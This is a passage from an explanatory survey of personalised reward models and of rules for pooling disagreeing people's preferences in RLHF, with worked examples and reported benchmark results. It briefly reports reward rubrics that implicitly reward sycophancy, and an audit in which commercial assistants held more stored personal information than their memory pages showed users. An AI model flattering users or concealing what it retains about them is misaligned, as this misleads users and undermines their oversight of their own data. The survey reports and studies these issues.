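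For a new user, PAL estimates only the weights that blend its prototypes, and until that user has made some choices, the average of the known users' weights serves as a first guess. More prototypes mean more weights to estimate, and in simulations with too few choices per user, modeling different tastes reduced accuracy. On real choices between Reddit summaries, moving from one prototype, which treats everyone alike, to five raised accuracy for known users only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the data, because the annotators had followed strict guidelines and the project that collected their choices had kept only annotators who agreed well with its own researchers.

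Shopping and film sites often recommend what similar customers liked, an approach called collaborative filtering. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference pairs. It links users and answers in a network, connecting each user to the answers they chose or rejected. It then repeatedly updates each user's vector from the vectors of linked answers, and each answer's vector from the vectors of linked users. Two people can therefore influence each other's vectors without having judged the same pair, if a chain of other users and answers connects them. In the reward model, the user's vector determines which of several small add-on modules scores the answer.

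For a new user, CoPL finds connected users and averages their vectors, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the new user's actual ones. Suppose the new user chose A over B and the only connected users are the two from the first example. Their predicted probabilities of choosing A over B are 85% and 13%, so at the simplest setting they get 87% and 13% of the weight. The weighted average of their vectors is (1.6, −0.6), which gives a predicted 77% chance that the new user prefers A. This takes no training, but it assumes that people who chose the same answers share the same tastes, and a few matching choices could be a coincidence.

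### Changing more of the reward model

A handful of weights may be too crude to capture someone's tastes. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each user instead gets a personal change to the reward model's own parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to adjust a large matrix of parameters by adding the product of two thin matrices. Liu and colleagues make all users share the first thin matrix, B, while each user i has their own second matrix, W_i:

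change for user i = B · W_i

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and thin matrices of width 8, W_i has 32,768 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full layer. This is far fewer than a separate model would need, but thousands of times more than PReF's six or eight weights. The researchers proved that sharing B reduces the amount of data needed, and that a policy trained on the resulting rewards is close to the best possible, apart from an error that depends on how much users differ. On Reddit summaries, the method reached 74.65% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method.

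*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) returns to a weighted sum, with only two basic reward functions, and learns the weights from which fitting starts. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, simulates fitting new users during training. For each training user, it starts from the same weights and takes one small step to fit a tenth of that user's choices. It then tests the result on the remaining choices and adjusts the shared starting weights and basic functions to improve later fits. Fitting a real new user starts from those weights and takes only one or a few steps.

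Suppose the shared starting weights are (0.5, 0.5), from which the model predicts a 48% chance that the user prefers A. If the user then chooses A, one step of size 1 moves the weights to about (0.76, 0.13) and the prediction to 57%. A few steps this small do not move the model far, so a good starting point matters.

The method also gives more weight in training to users whom the model still predicts badly after the step. Each user's loss is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the loss. At the researchers' settings, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. On PRISM, accuracy for new users was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a pooled reward, so personalisation improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

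P-TTT, the September 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, updates part of the reward model at the moment of use. It is their answer to the problem that reward models mostly ignore which of the pasted examples a user chose. As the model reads each past pair, it forms an internal vector k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. P-TTT uses them to change a matrix W in some of the model's layers:

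new W = old W + η · v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, and v is a direction, derived from the model's final scoring layer, that is associated with higher rewards. When the model later scores a new answer with internal vector k, the score changes in proportion to the sum of (k⁺ − k⁻) · k over the past pairs. This raises the scores of answers that resemble the user's past choices and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected answers.

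If brevity and warmth stood in for the internal vectors, a past choice of A over B would raise the score of a new answer at (0.9, 0.1) by 0.38 and lower that of one at (0.2, 0.8) by 0.46. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels would reverse the sign of both changes, and Wang and colleagues proved that this holds exactly for a single layer. When they tested swapping the labels, 78% of initially correct predictions changed, compared with 14% when the examples were in the prompt. The update formula is simple enough to apply as the model reads, without the slower calculation used in ordinary training. Scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than with the examples in the prompt, because the model did not have to reread them for each new answer. All three test datasets used simulated users.

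### Users who fit no learned pattern

All these methods rely on patterns in other people's choices, which a new user may not follow. The table gives the likely result for each method. The last column is based mainly on how the methods work, because few of the experiments included users with truly unfamiliar tastes.

| Method | Work done for a new user | Likely result if the user fits no learned pattern |
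|---|---|---|
| PReF | Fits one weight per feature | Weights stay near zero, so the reward hardly distinguishes between answers |
| LoRe | Fits a blend of basic rewards | The closest blend, even if it is a poor match |
| Variational preference learning | Passes a few choices through an encoder | A vector near the average or near the wrong type of user |
| PAL | Fits a blend of prototypes | An ideal point at the edge of the region between prototypes |
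| CoPL | Averages the vectors of similar users | An average of poor matches, or no estimate if nobody is connected |
| Shared low-rank adaptation | Fits a personal matrix | Changes only in the shared directions, and a risk of fitting noise |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Takes one or a few steps from a shared start | A reward still close to the starting point |
| P-TTT | Updates the model once per past pair | Little change for answers unlike those the user has judged |

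Blending can fail no matter how many choices the user makes. Suppose a user with weights (−1, −1) wants long, cool answers, but the model can only blend the two users from the first example. When offered a brief, warm answer and a long, cool one, with a feature difference of (0.7, 0.5), this user picks the brief, warm one 23% of the time. Every possible blend predicts between 57% and 71%, so more choices would help the model select a better blend but would never correct the prediction. PReF's weights can take any value, so it could learn (−1, −1) from a few choices.

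PReF cannot recover in this way when the missing pattern is a feature. If a user cares only about whether an answer cites its sources, and no feature reflects citations, the features will not predict their choices. The penalty then pulls the weights towards zero and the predictions towards 50%, which may be worse than using a pooled reward that at least favours clear and accurate answers. Pulling the weights towards the average user's instead would avoid this. The rule for choosing questions does not help, because it measures uncertainty about the weights and assumes the features are adequate.

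Cai and colleagues' model was 37.9% accurate for the tenth of new PRISM users it served worst, below the 50% expected from guessing, even with the extra emphasis on such users. Without that emphasis, it was 37.2% accurate. Some of the shortfall is due to chance. Each person had only about three test conversations, so the lowest tenth includes people who scored low by luck as well as people with unusual preferences.

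The same shortage of data makes it hard to tell when a reward function fits a single user badly. A developer could hold back five of the user's answers and use the personal reward function only if it predicted at least four of them, but random predictions would pass that test 19% of the time.

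## Scoring answers against a written description of the user

The weights and vectors in the previous section mean nothing to the user they describe. Several newer methods use text instead. A language model reads the evidence about a user and writes a description, z_u. A judge, which may be the same model or a different one, then takes the description into account when it scores answers:

r_u(x, y) = r(x, y | z_u)

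The description can be a summary of the user's preferences, a persona (a short portrait of the user) or a rubric (a list of criteria). Some judges output only a number, while others write their reasoning first.

### One rubric and two answers

Suppose a user often asks for feedback on their writing. Their past choices suggest that they want short feedback with the main problem first, prefer to make changes themselves and like to know what to keep. They now ask whether an invitation to a fundraising dinner is ready to send, but the invitation has no date.

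Answer A is "The invitation has no date, so add one before you send it. The last paragraph repeats the first and could go." Answer B is "This is a lovely invitation and your enthusiasm really comes through! Maybe double-check the details, but I'm sure people will come."

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The first sentence names the most serious problem | Yes | No |
| The answer has fewer than 50 words | Yes | Yes |
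| The answer leaves the rewriting to the user | Yes | Yes |
| The answer points to a particular sentence that works well | No | No |
| Share of criteria met | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With β = 0.1, training on these scores would multiply the odds of A against B by about 12.

Suppose "be supportive" replaced the first and last criteria in the rubric. A judge that equates support with praise would score A at 2/3 and B at 1, and training would multiply the odds of producing B rather than A by about 28. A judge that equates support with preventing an embarrassing mistake would reverse the scores. The same rubric could train opposite behaviours, depending on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists ambiguity among the properties of a rubric's wording that affect training. Broad values can also have side effects. *From Preference Data to Personalization*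 describes rubrics that implicitly reward sycophancy by giving too much weight to values such as user autonomy.

Two judges are much more likely to agree on whether an answer points to a particular sentence. But a checkable criterion can still be the wrong one. The policy could learn to praise one sentence in every draft, even when the draft is bad. The 50-word limit would also be a mistake if the user asked for a detailed critique.

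### Training the model that writes the summary

A summary can be accurate and still not help to predict what a user will choose. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, give an example from simulated users who prefer to hear about either cats or dogs. After reading one user's past choices, an untrained model wrote that the user liked short, factual information, but did not mention which animal they preferred. The researchers' method, PLUS, trains the summariser to write what the reward model needs to know. It repeats these steps:

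1. The summariser reads a few of a user's past conversations and writes a summary, usually of under 50 words.
2. The reward model reads the summary and a new prompt, and scores two answers, one of which the user chose.
3. The summariser earns a reward equal to minus the usual preference loss, so it earns more when the reward model gave a higher probability to the user's actual choice.
4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes summaries that earned high rewards more likely.
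5. The reward model trains on the same pairs and summaries to reduce the same loss.

For a user who likes cats, a summary that mentions cats should get the highest reward, one that mentions only style a lower reward, and one that mentions dogs the lowest. The summariser learns from these differences to name the animal the user likes, so nobody has to write example summaries for it to imitate. An earlier method, *RLPF*, also rewarded summaries for how well they predicted behaviour, but it kept the predictor fixed.

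Joint training greatly improved predictions for simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. A 3-billion-parameter summariser and a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, trained together, predicted 69.4% of choices, compared with 58.1% for a pooled reward. Training only the reward model gave 59.9%. Replacing the summariser with GPT-4o and using a larger reward model gave 59.3%, so a stronger summariser did not make up for the lack of joint training.

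Nam and colleagues report a 25% improvement on new users and topics over the best earlier personalised reward model. The closest comparison in their detailed results is the pet experiment, where they trained the models on users who liked cats or dogs and tested them on users who liked birds or rabbits. PLUS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for a reward model that read the past conversations directly, a relative gain of 29%. This shows that the summariser had learned to look for a favourite animal, which is simpler than most real preferences.

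Results on PRISM's real users were weaker. For users already in the training data, PLUS predicted choices in new conversations with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a pooled reward. For 308 new users, the pooled reward was more accurate, at 62.9% compared with 59.7% for PLUS. The researchers suggest that the pooled reward did well by predicting what the majority would choose, and that PRISM is too small for such varied preferences.

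In PLUS's best-known result, GPT-4o answered new PRISM users' prompts with and without a PLUS summary of the user, and the answers written with the summary won 72% to 28%. A reward model, rather than a person, judged the answers using each user's survey ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity. It had predicted new users' actual choices with only 62.3% accuracy. Like PReF's volunteer study, the test had no control using another user's preferences. Many of the published summaries describe a preference for detailed, balanced or factual answers, which the reward model might have favored for almost anyone.

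A more informative test used real choices made by new PRISM users. GPT-4o picked the answer the user had preferred 65.9% of the time without the summary and 72.1% with it. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% in both cases.

### Writing new criteria for each prompt

In *P-GenRM* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model that writes a new description of the user for every prompt, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in a relaxed chat. The model reads the prompt, some of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes an "evaluation chain": a persona for the situation, weighted criteria, an assessment of each answer and the final scores.

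Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluation chains written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, after a filter has removed the poor ones. It then practises by reinforcement learning without seeing the user's stated preferences, so it has to infer them from past choices:

reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness

Coverage is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the chain reflects the user's stated or synthetic preferences. Correctness is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. A chain with a coverage of 0.6 that leads to the right answer gets a reward of 1.3, while one with perfect coverage that leads to the wrong answer gets 0.5. In the last stage, the model trains on a growing share of difficult pairs, and the reward depends only on correctness.

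The researchers tested P-GenRM on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Both datasets contained only pairs on which automated judges tended to disagree. The 8-billion-parameter version predicted 72.7% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled reward model of the same size.

Extra computation at the time of scoring added about 3 percentage points, for accuracies of 75.9% and 68.1%. In this setting the model writes 16 evaluation chains for the user, each based on a separate guess about their preferences. It also scores the answers from the viewpoint of eight similar users. To find them, it sorts users into 50 clusters according to their inferred preferences and searches the closest one. The final score is:

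average score from the user's own chains + average score from similar users

Including similar users mainly saved computation. Writing 32 chains for the user alone gave almost the same accuracy, 75.6% and 67.7%, as combining 16 chains for the user with evidence from eight similar users. Relying on similar users alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%, worse than the pooled model. Accuracy also fell when the number of similar users was doubled to 16, perhaps because the additional users were less similar.

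The formula gives equal weight to the average score from the user's own chains and the average from similar users' chains, so similar users can override the user's own preferences. If the user's chains give A an average of 8 and B an average of 6, but similar users' chains give A 5 and B 8, B wins by 14 to 13. To check for harm to people with uncommon tastes, the researchers measured accuracy separately for each cluster. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, and the average across clusters was almost the same as the overall accuracy, so small clusters did no worse on average. But the researchers ran this check without the extra computation, so it did not test the step that uses similar users.

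### Checking descriptions against the evidence

A language model can easily invent a plausible reason for someone's choice. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) filters out bad explanations without training the model. For each pair of answers from the user's past choices, the model predicts which one the user chose and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions and keeps the set that best predicts the user's other choices. The model turns these explanations into a persona, and SynthesizeMe selects the most informative past choices to show the judge as examples.

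With a 70-billion-parameter judge, SynthesizeMe reached 62.0% accuracy on Chatbot Arena, 4.4 points better than a judge given a running list of facts about the user, which the researchers modelled on ChatGPT's memory. But the judge reached the same accuracy with the user's past choices alone, and the persona alone lowered its accuracy to 53.7%, from 56.7% with no information about the user. Personas were more useful to an 8-billion-parameter judge, raising its accuracy from 53.7% to as much as 59.2%. Adding personas to a fine-tuned reward model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

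Some methods use a person's own writing as evidence, so the user does not have to compare answers. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads one or a few writing samples, reasons about their style and scores how well new texts match it. They built its training pairs from the work of 63 authors. In each pair, the better text was another piece by the same author or a lightly reworded sample, and the worse text came from a different author or a language model. The model learned first from written examples of reasoning, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for scoring the better text higher.

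The 7-billion-parameter version was 92% to 95% accurate on authors it had not seen, about the same as a general model ten times its size. The test sets covered only a few authors and measured whether the model recognised a person's writing style, which may differ from the style that person wants in answers. For example, a lawyer who writes dense legal prose may still want plain explanations from an assistant.

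*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) presents PARL, which learns a rubric of yes/no criteria for each user. A model reads some of the user's past texts and proposes criteria, each covering a single feature. PARL then tests every criterion on those texts and, at the strictest setting, drops any criterion that even one text fails. This removes criteria specific to a single task, but would keep a criterion such as "uses complete sentences", which almost any text meets.

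Reinforcement learning addresses that problem by rewarding the model when its rubric scores the person's real text above imitations by other models. Without this comparison, the rubrics became so lenient that both real product reviews and imitations met every criterion almost every time. With it, real reviews met all the criteria 93.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary model's reviews and 90.5% for the best imitation. Across three kinds of writing, real text led the best imitation by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The lead may be small partly because the imitations were good, as they came from models trained for the task.

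Training also made the rubrics more reliable. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model produced usable rubrics for only 49% to 75% of users, while the trained versions did so for at least 99%. The untrained model often failed because it invented criteria. However, like PersRM-R1, PARL learns only how people write. *Personalized RewardBench* uses rubrics that describe what a user wants from an answer, and pairs an answer that follows that user's rubric with one that violates it.

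### Written descriptions compared with numerical vectors

The evidence does not show that written descriptions are generally more accurate than vectors. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scored 72.7% and variational preference learning, which represents each user as a vector, scored 58.1%. But P-GenRM also reasons before scoring and learned from a much stronger model, so the written description may not account for the difference. On new PRISM users, PLUS and variational preference learning were about equally accurate, and both did worse than a pooled reward.

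PLUS can learn about a user from ordinary conversations, whereas variational preference learning needs a record of which answer the user chose from each past pair. For the simulated users who valued helpfulness or honesty, removing the rejected answers from the past conversations lowered PLUS's accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.3%. Descriptions written by one model also work with others, as when GPT-4o used summaries written by a much smaller model.

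Vectors record the strength of a user's preferences better than written descriptions do. A weight of 2 on brevity and −1 on warmth specifies exactly how the two trade off, while "prefers concise answers" leaves that trade-off to the judge's interpretation. Vectors also make it possible to calculate which question would reveal most about the user, as PReF does. They take less compute to use, because a weighted sum needs only a few multiplications, while a judge that writes out its reasoning generates a page of text.

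Named criteria make unwanted incentives easier to find. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that weights each criterion in a rubric. The researchers fitted the weights to choices a language model made while following the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, a document that explicitly discourages sycophancy. For one of the three models they tested, the weight on sycophancy was still positive. Because the rubric listed sycophancy separately, they could see and correct the problem. In a learned vector, the same incentive could be spread across several unnamed numbers.

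### Wrong, outdated and private descriptions

A user can read a description such as "prefers detailed explanations" and object if it is wrong, which is impossible with a list of numbers. Nam and colleagues propose letting users edit or delete parts of their summaries, but they did not test whether this improves the answers. A correction also may not last, because the summariser could repeat the mistake when it processes the same conversations again. The system would therefore need to store the correction as separate evidence.

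Users also have trouble spotting a description that is too general. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o-mini judged that the best personas matched their own user 56.1% of the time, but personas also matched a randomly chosen user 46% to 47% of the time. A persona about valuing accuracy and clear explanations will seem right to most people, so a user may approve it without noticing that it leaves out how their preferences differ from other people's.

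Other descriptions are too specific. P-GenRM uses criteria that are not in PRISM's survey, such as "Philosophical Engagement" and "Breadth of Ideas", and presents this as a strength. Some of these criteria may capture real preferences that users never thought to mention. Others may come from the subject of a few conversations, in which case the policy would learn to add philosophy to answers for someone who had once asked about ethics.

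Even a readable and accurate summary may not explain the scores. PLUS rewards the summariser for helping the reward model predict the user's choices, not for informing the user accurately. As the two models train together, a phrase such as "values balance" could come to affect the scores in a way that a human reader would not guess. Developers could test for this by editing one phrase at a time and checking whether the scores change as a reader would expect.

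Descriptions also go out of date, and how quickly depends on the person. Someone who has used British spelling for years and asks for one letter in American English probably has not changed their preference. Someone who changes jobs every few months may need new entries often. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when to update its memory of a user. The rubric has criteria that apply to everyone, such as whether an entry is current, and adds criteria for a particular user where the general ones are not enough. The main reward depends on whether the model can later answer questions correctly from its memory. If it does, edits that score well on the rubric receive extra reward.

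Written descriptions can expose private information to anyone who obtains them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT stored about its users and found that 28% of entries contained personal data as defined by European data protection law and 52% contained psychological information. Most entries (84%) came directly from what the user had said, so a description can be accurate and still expose private information. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details before training. A numerical vector is harder to read, but it may still encode a health condition or a political view, and the user is less likely to find out.

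Users can check only the text a company shows them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited the memories of commercial assistants and found that asking the assistants about specific personal details revealed, on average, 21.2% more stored information than the memory page displayed. The gap was 34.9% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for Claude. In one test, Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the information they had stored.

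## Building one reward for a group whose members disagree

A model sometimes has to give many people the same answer, for example because a public chatbot does not know who is asking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add that one policy for everyone can be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In either case, the developer needs a group reward, and reasonable rules for building one can rank different answers highest.

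Suppose a developer somehow knows what three answers are worth to each member of a group, on a common scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of members | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 40% of members | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Five common rules give three different winners:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (rivals beaten) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
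| Borda count (share of comparisons won) | 60% | 50% | 40% | A |
| Average worth | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |
| Nash welfare (worths multiplied) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | B |
| Worth to the worst-off group | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C |

In a majority vote, A beats each rival by 60 to 40. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, is the chance that an answer wins against a randomly chosen rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 60% of those with C, so its count is 50%. Nash welfare multiplies worths instead of adding them. B scores 0.9^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 ≈ 0.65, and any answer that is worthless to someone scores 0. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues trained policies under the last three rules in 2024, learning a separate reward for each party.

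### A pooled reward ranks answers by Borda count

A developer who fits a pooled reward has chosen one of these rules, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

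At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its rivals, equals the recorded average. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest win rates must have the highest scores. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. Both recorded rates are 60%, which matches the average of the predictions but not either one. If the starting policy gives the three answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes the policy give A about 93% of the time, although A is worthless to 40% of the members.

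Borda counts usually favour compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an answer can do well because it is consistently acceptable, even if another has stronger support in a direct comparison. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large types of user. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The average favours long or short summaries, but the Borda count favours medium. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since medium is the only length with some value for everyone.

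A more serious objection is that the result depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose someone adds a clumsier copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B. B wins every comparison with its copy, so its Borda count rises to 67%, while A's stays at 60%. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem especially relevant to language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The effect persists even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind.

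Members can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 40% claim to prefer B to C, B wins all its comparisons with C and reaches a Borda count of 70%. They then get B, which is worth 0.4 to them, instead of A, which is worth nothing to them.

Developers can change the rule by changing the data or the training loss. Many keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. The copy of B would not affect the winner under this rule, but a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous one. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training losses that correspond to several classical voting rules.

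### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

A Borda count records how often people prefer an answer but doesn't directly measure how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may miss money they need for college. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes a similar point with two pairs of answers. The worse answer contains an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. People choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally important.

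Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average worth from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses an example in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the members and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. If people always choose what is worth more to them, both populations split 50/50, so no one can tell from the comparisons whether B is better or worse than A on average. They also proved that the pooled reward ranks answers correctly if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. That condition is plausible for random error, but not for the Pell Grant, which matters far more to one group than to the other.

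Inconsistent choices can improve the pooled reward. People tend to choose less consistently when two answers are close in worth to them, so the rate of their mistakes gives some information about how much they care. In the A/B/C example, A is worth only 0.1 more than B to the 60%. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency, the pooled reward is highest for A only when those members choose A over B at least about 87% of the time. Below that, it is highest for B, which also has the highest average worth.

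### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training fits them to the recorded choices through:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, turns the result into a probability, much as the logistic function does. A large s suggests that something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging, affects the answer's score. If the model could recover the true worths in the example, A would have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.49, while C would have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0. A cautious developer could rank answers by a low percentile of their distributions, which would put C first.

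The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, with half the labels based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. This drop exposed the conflict even though the model had no information about which standard each label used.

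They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model that ranked answers by their 1st percentile did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the mean of the same distributions gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from the caution of ranking by a low percentile. The experiment mixed two standards of judgement, rather than two groups of people with different tastes. A wide distribution can show a developer that people disagree, but not who objects or how much is at stake for them.

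### Why scores cannot simply be added across people

If developers record who made each choice, they can fit a separate reward for each person and average the results. The best-known argument for adding people's utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. The theorem assumes that each person and the group as a whole have coherent preferences about risky options, that the group treats its members alike, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by the sum of its members' utilities.

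However, scores fitted to comparisons are not utilities on a common scale. Write v_u for what an answer is worth to user u and k_u for how consistently that user chooses. The Bradley-Terry model becomes:

P(A over B) = σ(k_u · (v_u(A) − v_u(B)))

Only the product of k_u and the difference in worth can be estimated from the data, so someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can look the same as someone who cares little but chooses carefully.

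This can change the winner. Suppose the 60% choose carefully, with k = 20, while the 40% are in a hurry, with k = 5. A's fitted score is then 20 × 0.1 = 2 points above B's for each majority member and 5 × 0.4 = 2 points below B's for each minority member. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points in favour of A, although B is worth 0.10 more on average. With k = 20 for everyone, the minority's gap would be 8 points and B would win, so the minority loses its better option because of how it answers the questions.

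Asking for ratings does not remove the problem, because people use the same scale differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that standardising each person's ratings does not necessarily make them comparable between people. Poddar and colleagues used preference probabilities in place of raw scores, but averaging these gives a Borda count again, which treats a person with little at stake the same as a person with a lot at stake.

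Adding people's scores together requires deciding how much each person's preferences count. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences about risky options all amount to adding utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. It is easy to justify giving severe illness more weight than a minor inconvenience, but harder to say whether one person's dislike of long answers outweighs another's dislike of short ones.

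Rules based on the worst-off group or on Nash welfare also need a meaningful zero. Adding 0.5 to all of the minority's scores changes none of their choices and leaves the order of the averages the same. But the minority's scores become 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and the rule that protects the worst-off group now picks B instead of C. Shirali and colleagues proved that only weighted sums, plus a constant, give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This is a strong argument against using the other two rules on comparison data alone. A developer could fix the zero, for example at each group's reward under the starting policy, but would have to justify that choice. The proof also assumes the link between rewards and choice probabilities is known, so it does not solve the problem of people who differ in consistency.

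Shirali and colleagues found that knowing only that the same annotator made two choices is enough to approximately correct DPO. They recommend training individual reward models to learn the average reward reliably and use the data efficiently, despite the resources this requires.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began with what they call an impossibility result. They compared a policy trained on the pooled reward with one trained on a single group's own reward, scoring both by the group's reward minus the KL penalty. According to their theorem, the pooled policy falls short by at least a constant times:

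ε(1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the data, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry choices and rewards that are weighted sums of bounded features. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because any single policy must disappoint someone if groups want different things, and max-min training only changes how the disappointment is shared.

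The method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each model to the users assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Train the policy with PPO. Before each update, find the group with the lowest expected reward and use that group's reward for the update.

In one test, GPT-4 played users in two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model was 67% accurate for one and 70% for the other. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for the larger group and fell to 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

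On one dataset, the max-min policy beat the original 7-billion-parameter model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. Max-min training used groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a policy trained on a pooled reward from equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. When the first group was ten times as large, the pooled-reward policy scored 55% and 45%. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 50 test prompts.

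Max-min training slightly improved results for the first group too, which suggests that the groups' wishes were largely compatible. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Neither test shows what happens when helping one group hurts another, as in the A/B/C example, where choosing C over B gives each minority member 0.1 more and each majority member 0.4 less.

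The rule would make the same choice if the minority were 1% of the group. That may be right when a bad answer could seriously harm a few people, but it is hard to defend for matters of style. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a paper on distributing resources, notes that one person with a welfare of zero brings both the max-min score and Nash welfare to zero, whatever happens to everyone else. If each user is treated as a separate group, one careless or dishonest user could decide the outcome.

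### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible damage by dividing the highest achievable average worth by the average worth that a method delivers. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. In the A/B/C example, a method that picks A has a ratio of 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17. The researchers assume that worths lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency k. With unlimited comparisons and a large k, their main results are:

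| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (RLHF or DPO) | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |

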